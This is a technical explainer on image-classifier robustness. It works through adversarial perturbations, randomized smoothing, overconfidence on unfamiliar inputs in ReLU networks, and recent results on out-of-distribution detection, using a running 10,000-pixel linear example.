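Here gₓ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, and g_θ is its gradient with respect to the parameters. Sensor noise and adversarial perturbations both change the input, by δ. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to gₓ, while an attacker chooses δ to point in the opposite direction to gₓ. Rounding and hardware faults change the parameters, by ν. Wrong labels act earlier, by changing the parameters that training produces, which changes the margin and both gradients.

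In the 10,000-pixel example, gₓ is the list of weights w, with a length of 1, and g_θ is the image x, with a length of about 50. The exact margin after both changes is

(w + ν)·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ + ν·x + ν·δ

so the approximation leaves out only ν·δ. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 on the pixels typically moves the margin by 0.05, and so does noise with τ = 0.001 on the weights. Together they typically move it by 0.07, because independent variances add up, and the omitted term contributes only about 0.005. Worst-case changes of the same size per pixel and per weight lower the margin by 5 each. These effects add up in full, so the margin falls from 2 to −8. An attacker who can reach both the image and the weights therefore needs only about half as large a change in each.

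In a deep network, the gradients themselves change as the input moves. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, bound the effect of an input change of ℓ2 size r on a class's confidence by

r·M₁ + ½r²·M₂ + smaller terms

M₁ is the length of the confidence's gradient, and M₂ is the confidence's strongest curvature. If M₁ is 1 and M₂ is 10, the curvature term is 5% of the linear term at r = 0.01 but equals it at r = 0.2, so the linear approximation is most reliable for very small changes.

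### The √d law

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies disturbances between the random and the worst case. The attacker receives m random directions and can combine them to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. (In this subsection, m is the number of directions, not the margin.) With m = 1, the attacker can choose only the strength of a random disturbance. With m = d, the number of pixels, the attacker can make any change, as in an ordinary adversarial attack.

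For a flat decision boundary at distance D, the smallest successful change has a length of about

√(d/m) · D

Only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it. On average, a random m-dimensional subspace contains a fraction m/d of the squared length of that perpendicular direction, so an attacker confined to that subspace must move √(d/m) times as far. In the 10,000-pixel example, D is 2.

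| Random directions available (m) | √(d/m) | Length of the smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | about 20 |
| 1 | 100 | about 200 |

An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one that reaches the boundary. The figure of 200 for a single random direction is a typical length. One random direction in 20 reaches the boundary within a length of about 100, and half need more than about 300. A change of length 200 would alter the typical pixel by 2, twice the range from black to white, so it cannot occur in a real image.

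The decision boundaries of deep networks are curved, so Fawzi and colleagues add a condition. At every point of the boundary between two classes, a ball of radius ρ must fit on either side and touch the boundary only from within its own region. The flatter the boundary, the larger the balls that fit. The law holds up to constant factors if

ρ ≥ 5ζ · D · d/m

where ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. With D = 2 and m = 250, ζ is about 1.3 and the radius must be at least about 500. The theorem then places the smallest successful change between about 10 and 21 with a probability of at least 80%, compared with about 12.6 for a typical subspace and a perfectly flat boundary. The condition becomes much stricter as m approaches 1, so the theorem says least about purely random noise in curved classifiers.

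Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on LeNet, VGG-F and VGG-19, using 1,000 images for each combination of network and data set. They varied m from 100% to 1% of the dimensions. On average, the smallest change they found was 1.00 to 1.10 times the length the law predicts. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of several classes meet, though the researchers did not measure curvature directly.

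The law also appears to hold approximately for subspaces that are not random. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation only from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The subspace of such perturbations had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, but they still found one that changed the predicted class and was invisible to a viewer.

### Why random tests miss adversarial weakness

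A tester who adds small random disturbances to an image will almost never find the direction that an attacker would use. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove this for changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image. If a flat boundary lies at distance D < r, each draw crosses it with a probability of at most

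½ · (1 − D²/r²)^(d/2)

In the 10,000-pixel example, a ball five times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation has a radius of 10, and the probability is below 10⁻⁸⁸. For a ball 20 times as large as the perturbation, the probability is still below two in a million. For a fixed ratio of r to D, it falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

Sutton and colleagues then compared attacks with random changes on real networks. For each image on which a gradient-based attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes up to a given multiple of the attack's length. They then counted the images that the network misclassified after at least one of these changes. The CIFAR-10 networks distinguished two classes at a time, and the figures for these networks are medians over pairs of classes.

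| Test images | Vulnerable to the attack | Of these, misclassified after a random change up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | 1.4% |

Random testing misses most of the weakness, as the theorem predicts, but it finds more errors than it would if the boundary were flat. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 colour values per image, 2,000 random draws at ten times the distance to a flat boundary should find an error for at most about 0.02% of images. The attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary because it searched along a single gradient direction, and the boundaries may also curve towards the image. The experiment therefore confirms the gap between random and adversarial robustness, but not its exact size.

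### Inferring nearby errors from noise

Random noise can still reveal adversarial weakness if it is strong enough to cause some errors. For a linear classifier, the share of errors μ under Gaussian noise of strength σ determines the distance to the boundary exactly:

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. In the 10,000-pixel example, 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary at σ = 0.86. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the distance to the boundary is 0.86 × 2.33 = 2, and the tester finds it without knowing the weights.

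*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that this relationship makes adversarial examples unsurprising. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10-sized image under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. The noise vector is typically 5.54 long, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is.

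To test the formula on deep networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produces a 1% error rate for each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

The formula is less dependable for a single image, where the errors that noise reveals first are not always the closest ones. In one ImageNet example, the noise errors in one wrong class implied an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, and an attack that could target any wrong class found one at 0.024.

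The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not assume a flat boundary, but it applies to noisy images instead of clean ones. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ < ½ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For example, if 1% are errors at σ = 0.1, at least half are within 0.23 of one. Raising this distance to 1 would require an error rate below 10⁻²³. The five networks that Ford and colleagues compared were already close to the largest distance possible for their error rates, so they could not become much more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

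Engineers can check a proposed defence with little compute by testing whether it improves accuracy under Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, and none improved accuracy under this noise. These defences had hidden the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the errors.

### Randomized smoothing

The formula can also serve as a guarantee if one changes the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of it and returns the class that f chooses most often. If f chooses the leading class with probability p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

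R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the prediction of g. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two classes looks for the base classifier that would suffer most. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that assign a share p_A of the original cloud to class A, the one that loses the most of this share has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share falls to

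Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. The radius is also the largest that p_A and p_B alone can guarantee, since the base classifier might be exactly this worst one.

In the 10,000-pixel example, the classifier still predicts A under noise of strength σ with probability Φ(2/σ). The guaranteed radius is therefore σ · (2/σ) = 2 for every σ, which is the true distance to the boundary. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, so here it only gives a distance that one could have calculated directly from the weights. For a deep network, which has no simple formula for this distance, smoothing can still give a guarantee.

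In practice, an engineer has to estimate p_A by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as A, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.05, the guaranteed radius in the linear example is only 0.19, although the true distance is 2. The guaranteed radius comes near the true distance only if the noise is strong.

Sutton and colleagues object that in high dimensions one would need exponentially many noisy copies to expect a single misclassification. This applies when the length of the noise is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary, but Gaussian noise of fixed σ gets longer as the number of pixels grows. In the example, σ = 1 gives noise of length about 100, and roughly one copy in 44 crosses the boundary, so a few thousand copies are enough for a useful estimate. The greater difficulty is that the base classifier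 must still recognise images under such heavy noise.

Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show this cost in accuracy. For each radius, the table uses the noise level that worked best:

| Noise level σ | Correct without an attack | Correct with a guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% (radius 0.5) |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% (radius 1), 19% (radius 2) |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% (radius 3) |

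The guarantee covers g but not f, and it is much weaker against attacks that change every pixel slightly. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing each one by 0.0013, a third of one step in an 8-bit image, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.5. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise distributions that give guarantees over regions of other shapes, and notes several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

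### Wrong labels and adversarial examples

A network that memorises wrong labels creates adversarial examples around them. It misclassifies each wrongly labelled training image, so any correctly classified image within distance r of one has an error within distance r. Suppose a test image has k training images of its own class within this distance, and a share q of the labels is wrong at random. The probability that at least one of the k labels is wrong is

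1 − (1 − q)^k

If 1% of training labels are wrong at random, the chance that at least one of a point's k neighbours is mislabelled is 63% for k = 100 and 99.3% for k = 500. Test accuracy may barely fall, because the misclassified region around each mislabelled point can be so small that ordinary test images almost never fall inside it. However, photographs probably seldom have hundreds of neighbours within an invisible perturbation, so mislabelled neighbours alone do not explain why attacks on image networks succeed so often.

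Memorisation can also increase vulnerability far from any mislabelled example, by putting weight on nuisance features. In the earlier example based on Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, the weights on 1,000 nuisance features were too small to matter on familiar data. But together they add 10 to ‖w‖₁, so an attacker who can shift every nuisance feature by 0.3 can lower the margin by 3, from 2 to −1. The same shift made the classifier fail on unfamiliar data without an attacker.

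In that work, Sanyal and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted data rather than under attack, so their experiments support this second mechanism only indirectly. Correct labels would not remove adversarial vulnerability, since the 10,000-pixel classifier is vulnerable without any label errors.

### Flat minima and robustness to attacks

Robustness to changes in the weights can guarantee robustness to changes in the input. Suppose a network's first layer is fully connected and multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the layer's sums by Wδ. The weight change

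ΔW = (Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖₂²

has exactly the same effect on this input, since ΔW·x = Wδ. Its ℓ2 size is at most ‖W‖·‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂. If no change to the first-layer weights up to size s alters the prediction, no input change smaller than s·‖x‖₂/‖W‖ can alter it either.

In the 10,000-pixel example, a weight change of ℓ2 size 0.04 just reaches the boundary, because 0.04 × 50 = 2. With ‖W‖ = 1, the corresponding input distance is 0.04 × 50 / 1 = 2, which is the correct value. The reverse guarantee does not hold in general, because a weight change can produce sums that no input change can, and weights in later layers can also change.

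This result is one reason to expect flat minima and adversarial robustness to occur together, but flatness as researchers usually measure it is a weaker property. They typically apply the same weight change to many images and average the loss, whereas the guarantee requires robustness to the worst weight change for each image separately. A flat loss can also be misleading, because multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the loss almost flat around images the network classifies correctly and confidently without moving the decision boundary, as in defensive distillation.

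Random weight noise provides even less protection. Dziedzic and Krishnan added it to VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked the network with Carlini and Wagner's method. Noise with σ = 0.01 hardly lowered clean accuracy but did not make the network more robust. Adding noise with σ = 0.02 only at test time lowered accuracy to chance.

### A common scale for inputs and parameters

It is hard to compare sensitivity to pixels with sensitivity to weights because the result depends on the units. If one rescales pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 and adjusts the weights to match, the gradient with respect to the pixels becomes 255 times smaller, although the network makes the same predictions. Shu and Zhu therefore measure the size of a perturbation by how far it moves the predicted probabilities. For a function f, such as the loss on the correct class, they define its influence as

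FI = ∇f · G⁺ · ∇fᵀ

Here ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the perturbation, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how strongly each small perturbation changes the predicted probabilities. FI is the largest squared change in f per squared unit of change in the probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the units of the perturbation. The definition allows inputs and parameters to be perturbed together, but Shu and Zhu perturbed them separately in their experiments.

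The independence from units has a price. With two classes, let p be the probability that the network gives the correct class, f the loss −log p, and g the gradient of the margin in favour of that class. Then ∇f = −(1 − p)g and G = p(1 − p)ggᵀ, so

FI = (1 − p)/p

The gradient g cancels out. In the 10,000-pixel example, if A is the correct class, FI is 0.135 whether the pixels or the weights change, although the distance to the boundary is 2 for the pixels and 0.04 for the weights. The same formula holds for more than two classes if the perturbation can change all the differences between logits independently, as a perturbation of a whole image or a whole network usually can. FI then gives the same information as the probability of the correct class.

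This may explain why Shu and Zhu found very similar patterns when they perturbed all the pixels and all the parameters of two CIFAR-10 networks. The measure is more informative for perturbations with fewer degrees of freedom than there are classes. When they calculated it separately for each pixel, they found a pixel where a slight change strongly affected the network's prediction.

### Where robustness does not carry over

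Networks that withstand random noise can still fail under adversarial attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that gradient-based attacks still worked on a network that compresses the signals in each convolutional layer and is robust to Gaussian noise. Studies disagree about how much training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately increased the distance to the nearest error. In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, even strong noise during training did little to reduce the share of vulnerable images, and it greatly lowered accuracy. The two studies used different measures, and an attack may still succeed on an image after the nearest error has moved slightly further away.

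Adversarial training usually helps against random noise too, but Ford and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network did no better than an ordinary network under noise, even though it withstood small perturbations better. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat, so the linear relationship between noise and distance does not apply.

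Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both made CIFAR-10 networks worse at recognising images in heavy fog or with reduced contrast, although adversarial training helped more against blur and Gaussian noise training helped more against noise. At the most severe contrast level, an ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly and an adversarially trained one 55.3%. Changing the contrast alters all pixels together, so it is neither a small perturbation nor independent noise.

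Compressing a noisy image can make a network misclassify it, even when people can hardly see the difference. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It classified 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used the published JPEG-compressed files.

Within a single network, robustness to parameter changes can also differ from robustness to attacks. *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (Pravin, Martino and colleagues, 2023) compares how removing selected parameters from image networks affects performance on clean images and on images altered by FGSM. In the paper, parameters are antifragile if removing them improves performance on the attacked images relative to the clean ones. Retraining only the robust and antifragile parameters raised the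 accuracy of ResNet and ShuffleNet on attacked images. The only attack tested was FGSM, so the gain may not hold against stronger attacks.

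## Why networks are confident about unfamiliar inputs

Unlike the images used to make adversarial examples, many inputs have no correct class, because they show something outside the training classes or nothing recognisable. Low confidence would warn a user about such inputs, but networks often classify them with high confidence. In *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) report that a network trained on handwritten digits averaged about 86% confidence on printed letters. Another network, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, averaged about 91% confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs of unrelated things.

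Networks are confident about unfamiliar inputs partly because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Confidence is low only when the largest logits are close together, and ordinary training does nothing to bring them together on inputs absent from the training data.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to create images that a network would classify with as much confidence as possible. The algorithm changes an image at random and keeps the result if the network is more confident that it belongs to some class than it was for any earlier image. Within 50 rounds, the algorithm turned random pixels into images that LeNet classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The images still looked like static, although the researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures.

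AlexNet, with its 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool in this way. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.6%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns. This raised the median to 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Most of these images were unrecognisable, but they often contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Many repeated the feature, and removing some copies often lowered the confidence slightly.

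Such an image is easy to construct for the 10,000-pixel classifier. Making every pixel with a positive weight white and every other pixel black gives a margin of 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, and the confidence differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². If the positive and negative weights are scattered irregularly, the image looks like static. However, random black and white pixels typically give a margin of about 0.5 in either direction, and so a confidence of about 0.6. Images with extreme confidence are very rare among random ones, but anyone who can repeatedly adjust an image to raise the network's score will find them.

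Nguyen and colleagues attribute their results to how classifiers divide the input space. Training places boundaries between the classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains training images. An image deep inside such a region gets high confidence even if it resembles no training image. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a generative model, which also estimates how probable the image is, could help discount these predictions. Later work cast doubt on this approach by showing that generative models sometimes assign higher probability to images from an unfamiliar source than to their own training images.

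Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. On MNIST this did not help, even after 15 rounds of evolving new images and adding them to the class. On ImageNet, it lowered the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class, because people had made them with the same kind of formula as the fooling images. It had learned to detect the formulas' style rather than whether an image shows anything.

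### Confidence far from the training data

The evolved images show that unjustified confidence is possible. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such confidence is practically unavoidable in ReLU networks if inputs can be arbitrarily large. As a number α grows, the scaled input αx moves away from the origin in a straight line, and for almost every x the network's confidence approaches 1.

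The proof starts from the linear pieces of a ReLU network. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network only adds and multiplies by constants, so each logit has the form

z_k = v_k·x + a_k

with a fixed list v_k and a fixed number a_k for class k. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. The region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

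Once the ray leaves a region, it can't come back, because the region is convex and would have to contain the whole stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the ray crosses only finitely many borders and stays in a single region after the last one. In that region, the logit of class k at the point αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k.

Let class j be the one with the largest value of v_k·x. Its lead over any other class k is

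α(v_j − v_k)·x + (a_j − a_k)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays constant, so the lead grows without limit. The confidence, 1/(1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes), therefore tends to 1.

The proof fails if two classes tie for the largest value of v_k·x. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no two classes have the same v_k within a region. Ties then occur only for a vanishingly small set of inputs, so the theorem covers "almost" every x. They consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this assumption. The theorem applies to fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU and the usual pooling steps. It does not cover transformers because they also multiply signals by one another and normalize them.

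The 10,000-pixel classifier is linear, so it has only one region. Multiplying the image by 5 raises its margin from 2 to 10 and its confidence from 0.88 to 0.99995, although the scaled image contains no new evidence for class A.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. It divides every lead by T, but a lead that grows without limit still grows without limit after the division. Multiplying the image by 10 at T = 2 gives the same confidence as multiplying it by 5 at T = 1. Rejecting low-confidence predictions also fails, because the predictions for these inputs have high confidence.

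Radial-basis networks behave differently. Their logits are sums over the training points x₁, x₂, …:

z_k = c_k1 · exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + c_k2 · exp(−γ‖x − x₂‖²) + …

Each term shrinks to almost nothing when x is far from its training point. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

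r² ≥ (1/γ) · log[C / log(1 + Kε)]

where C is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. With ten classes, C = 10 and γ = 1, all probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance above 2.2. Hein and colleagues describe finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

### Images have a limited range

The theorem applies as α grows without limit, but pixel values cannot exceed the value for white. In the 10,000-pixel example, multiplying the image by five gives pixel values of 2.6 and 2.4. Clipping them to the permitted range turns every pixel white, which lowers the margin to 0 and the confidence to 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that any image with permitted pixel values gets unjustified confidence.

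Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested what happens in practice. They generated images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor α by which each had to be multiplied for a network's confidence to reach 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then clipped the scaled images to the permitted range. On each of the four data sets, the network's confidence was still above 95% for more than 98% of the clipped images.

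These clipped images are valid but unusual inputs. At α = 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to their maximum, so the image is mostly white with scattered coloured pixels. The linear growth that the proof relies on can evidently produce high confidence within the permitted range, as it also does in the black-and-white image with a margin of 50.

### Training for low confidence on noise

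Since rescaling the logits doesn't help, Hein and colleagues changed the training instead, using a method they call CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation). Half of the images in each batch are noise, and the loss penalizes the network for giving any class a high probability on them. To make the noise look less uniform, they either shuffle the pixels of a training image or draw random pixels, then blur the result and restore its contrast.

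A network trained to have low confidence on these noise images can still have high confidence on images close to them. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) therefore uses PGD, the stepwise gradient attack, to change each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence as much as possible. It then trains the network to have low confidence on the changed image. This is adversarial training with noise images instead of photographs and confidence instead of the classification loss.

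The table shows mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC in brackets measures how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 test images from the images in that row.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 (0.856) | 0.761 (0.850) | 0.764 (0.852) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 (0.850) | 0.327 (0.978) | 0.263 (0.981) |
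| Noise | 0.825 (0.827) | 0.100 (1.000) | 0.100 (1.000) |
| Noise changed to raise confidence | 1.000 (0.035) | 0.985 (0.032) | 0.112 (0.999) |

The ordinary network was fairly confident even on plain noise. After PGD changed the noise, the network's confidence was practically 1, and almost every noise image ranked above the real photographs. The 10,000-pixel classifier would react the same way. Uniform noise typically gives it a margin of only about 0.3 in either direction, but changing each pixel by up to 0.3 can raise the margin by about 25.

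CEDA worked on plain noise but failed on the changed noise, while ACET worked on both. Neither method reduced accuracy, since the test error stayed between 8.4% and 8.9%. But neither had any useful effect on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10 than like noise. In use, a CIFAR-10 classifier would be more likely to receive unfamiliar photographs like these than noise.

High confidence far from the data also remained possible, as the theorem implies. With ACET, the median α needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and only 3.4% of the clipped images still had confidence above 95%, compared with about half on SVHN.

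### Uncertain weights

The confidence in Hein and colleagues' theorem comes from extending one set of weights far beyond the data as if their values were exact. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, instead describe the weights by a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values, and average the predictions over this distribution. With two classes, the resulting confidence is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with

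z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

Here m is the margin with the trained weights, and v is the variance of the margin when the weights vary. Since z is zero only when m is zero, the averaging doesn't move the decision boundary.

Far along a ray, m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α², so z levels off. In the 10,000-pixel example, the image has a length of about 50, so if each weight has an independent uncertainty with standard deviation 0.02, the margin has a standard deviation of 1. The confidence is then 0.84 for the original image and 0.95 for the image scaled fivefold, and it never exceeds 0.96 at any scale.

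Kristiadi and colleagues prove that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to keep the confidence below a bound smaller than 1 for all ReLU networks with two classes. But the bound may be too close to 1 to be useful. In the example, their general bound is only about 10⁻³⁵ below 1, because it also covers a ray that points exactly along the weights.

Greater uncertainty in the weights lowers the limit, but it can also lower the confidence on familiar images. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight, the confidence is about 0.65 for the original image and for every enlarged version of it. Kristiadi and colleagues reduce this problem with a Laplace approximation, which assigns less uncertainty to directions in weight space where the training loss rises sharply, because the training data determine the weights well in those directions. They choose the overall scale of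 the uncertainty so that confidence is high on held-out familiar images and low on random noise.

In one test, the network had to distinguish the two CIFAR-10 classes that are hardest to tell apart. On noise multiplied by 100, treating the last layer as uncertain lowered mean confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% and raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 0.995. Mean confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

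The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and experiments with more classes gave less consistent results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered the mean confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST, it left the confidence at 99.9%, with an AUROC of only 0.096. An approximation that covers all layers, which needs more computation, did much better on MNIST, with a confidence of 55.6% and an AUROC of 0.973. On real images the gains were small. For example, the last-layer method raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN from 0.958 to 0.964.

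Confidence that levels off at 0.96 is still far too high for an input the network has no information about. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) therefore adds a random function to each logit. The function's average is zero, so it doesn't change the mean logits, but its variance grows in proportion to α³. In the formula above, z then shrinks in proportion to 1/√α, and the confidence falls to 0.5. The paper also extends the result to K classes, where the confidence approaches 1/K.

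This solves the problem that Hein and colleagues' theorem describes, but the added variance depends on distance from the training data. A photograph of an unknown animal has the same range of pixel values as one of a known animal and may be no farther from that data. Recognising it as unfamiliar requires features that distinguish the two animals.

### How well current models recognise unfamiliar inputs

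Researchers test this by mixing familiar images with images from classes absent from the training data. They report the AUROC and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Softmax confidence is still a weak indicator of whether an input is unfamiliar to an ImageNet classifier. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022, it had an AUROC of 0.783 on unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes and 0.823 on less similar ones. The false acceptance rates were 74% and 72%. Other scores computed from the same logits varied widely. GEN, which uses many of the class probabilities instead of only the largest, had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.900. The energy score, the logarithm of exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K), had AUROCs of only 0.648 and 0.526,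 where chance is 0.5.

Comparing images by a model's internal features usually works better. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measured each image's distance to its nearest neighbours among the familiar images, using features from DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. On four collections of unfamiliar images, this gave an average AUROC of 0.922 and a false acceptance rate of 28%. A confidence score from CLIP, which compares the image with the class names, gave 0.908 and 43%.

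Larger models have also made it easier to separate similar collections. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used features from the newer DINOv3 without further training. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The confidence of Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-100 network separated the same two collections with an AUROC of 0.718.

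Barkley and colleagues compared this detector with a simpler one that measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the familiar data, allowing for how much those features normally vary in each direction. Both detectors improved as the models grew, and the difference between them nearly disappeared. The researchers found the same pattern in the Qwen3 language models, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But DINOv3, which supplied the image features, was trained on more than a billion images. These probably included many objects like those in CIFAR-10, so the test images that were unfamiliar to the detector were probably familiar to DINOv3.

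The results also depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a very hard test from mistakes in ImageNet. They collected 655 validation images that show something outside the 1,000 classes, although the original annotators had assigned them to one. For example, a fish called a Denison barb was labelled "electric ray". The table gives results for EVA02-L, which classified 91.5% of ImageNet images correctly once such errors were corrected.

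| Unfamiliar images | False acceptance rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that collection. Among the eight classifiers tested, the lowest false acceptance rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%, for a version of DINOv3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The task is hard because the images had already misled human annotators. The ImageNet training set may contain similar mistakes, so the networks may have learned the wrong names for some of these objects.

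In use, a detector with a false acceptance rate of 65% would raise mostly false alarms. Given 10,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, it would flag 500 of the familiar ones and 35 of the unfamiliar ones.

Models that match images with text can detect unfamiliar objects better if they have names for them. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class and flagged an image if it matched these names too well compared with the ImageNet classes. This lowered the false acceptance rate of SigLIP2, the best such model, from 71.8% to 51.3%. When they supplied the correct names of the objects in the test, the rate fell to 6.0%. The model's features therefore contain most of the information needed to detect unfamiliar objects, but no one can list in advance everything that a classifier might encounter.

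Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar images can also improve it, but the usual test overstates the benefit. That test trains the detector on half of a collection of unfamiliar images and tests it on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared this with training only on other collections. For a linear detector that uses the network's features, the average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.917 on ImageNet and from 0.945 to 0.747 on CIFAR-100. A score that used no unfamiliar images had an AUROC of 0.891 on ImageNet and 0.808 on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 it detected new collections better than the trained detector did.

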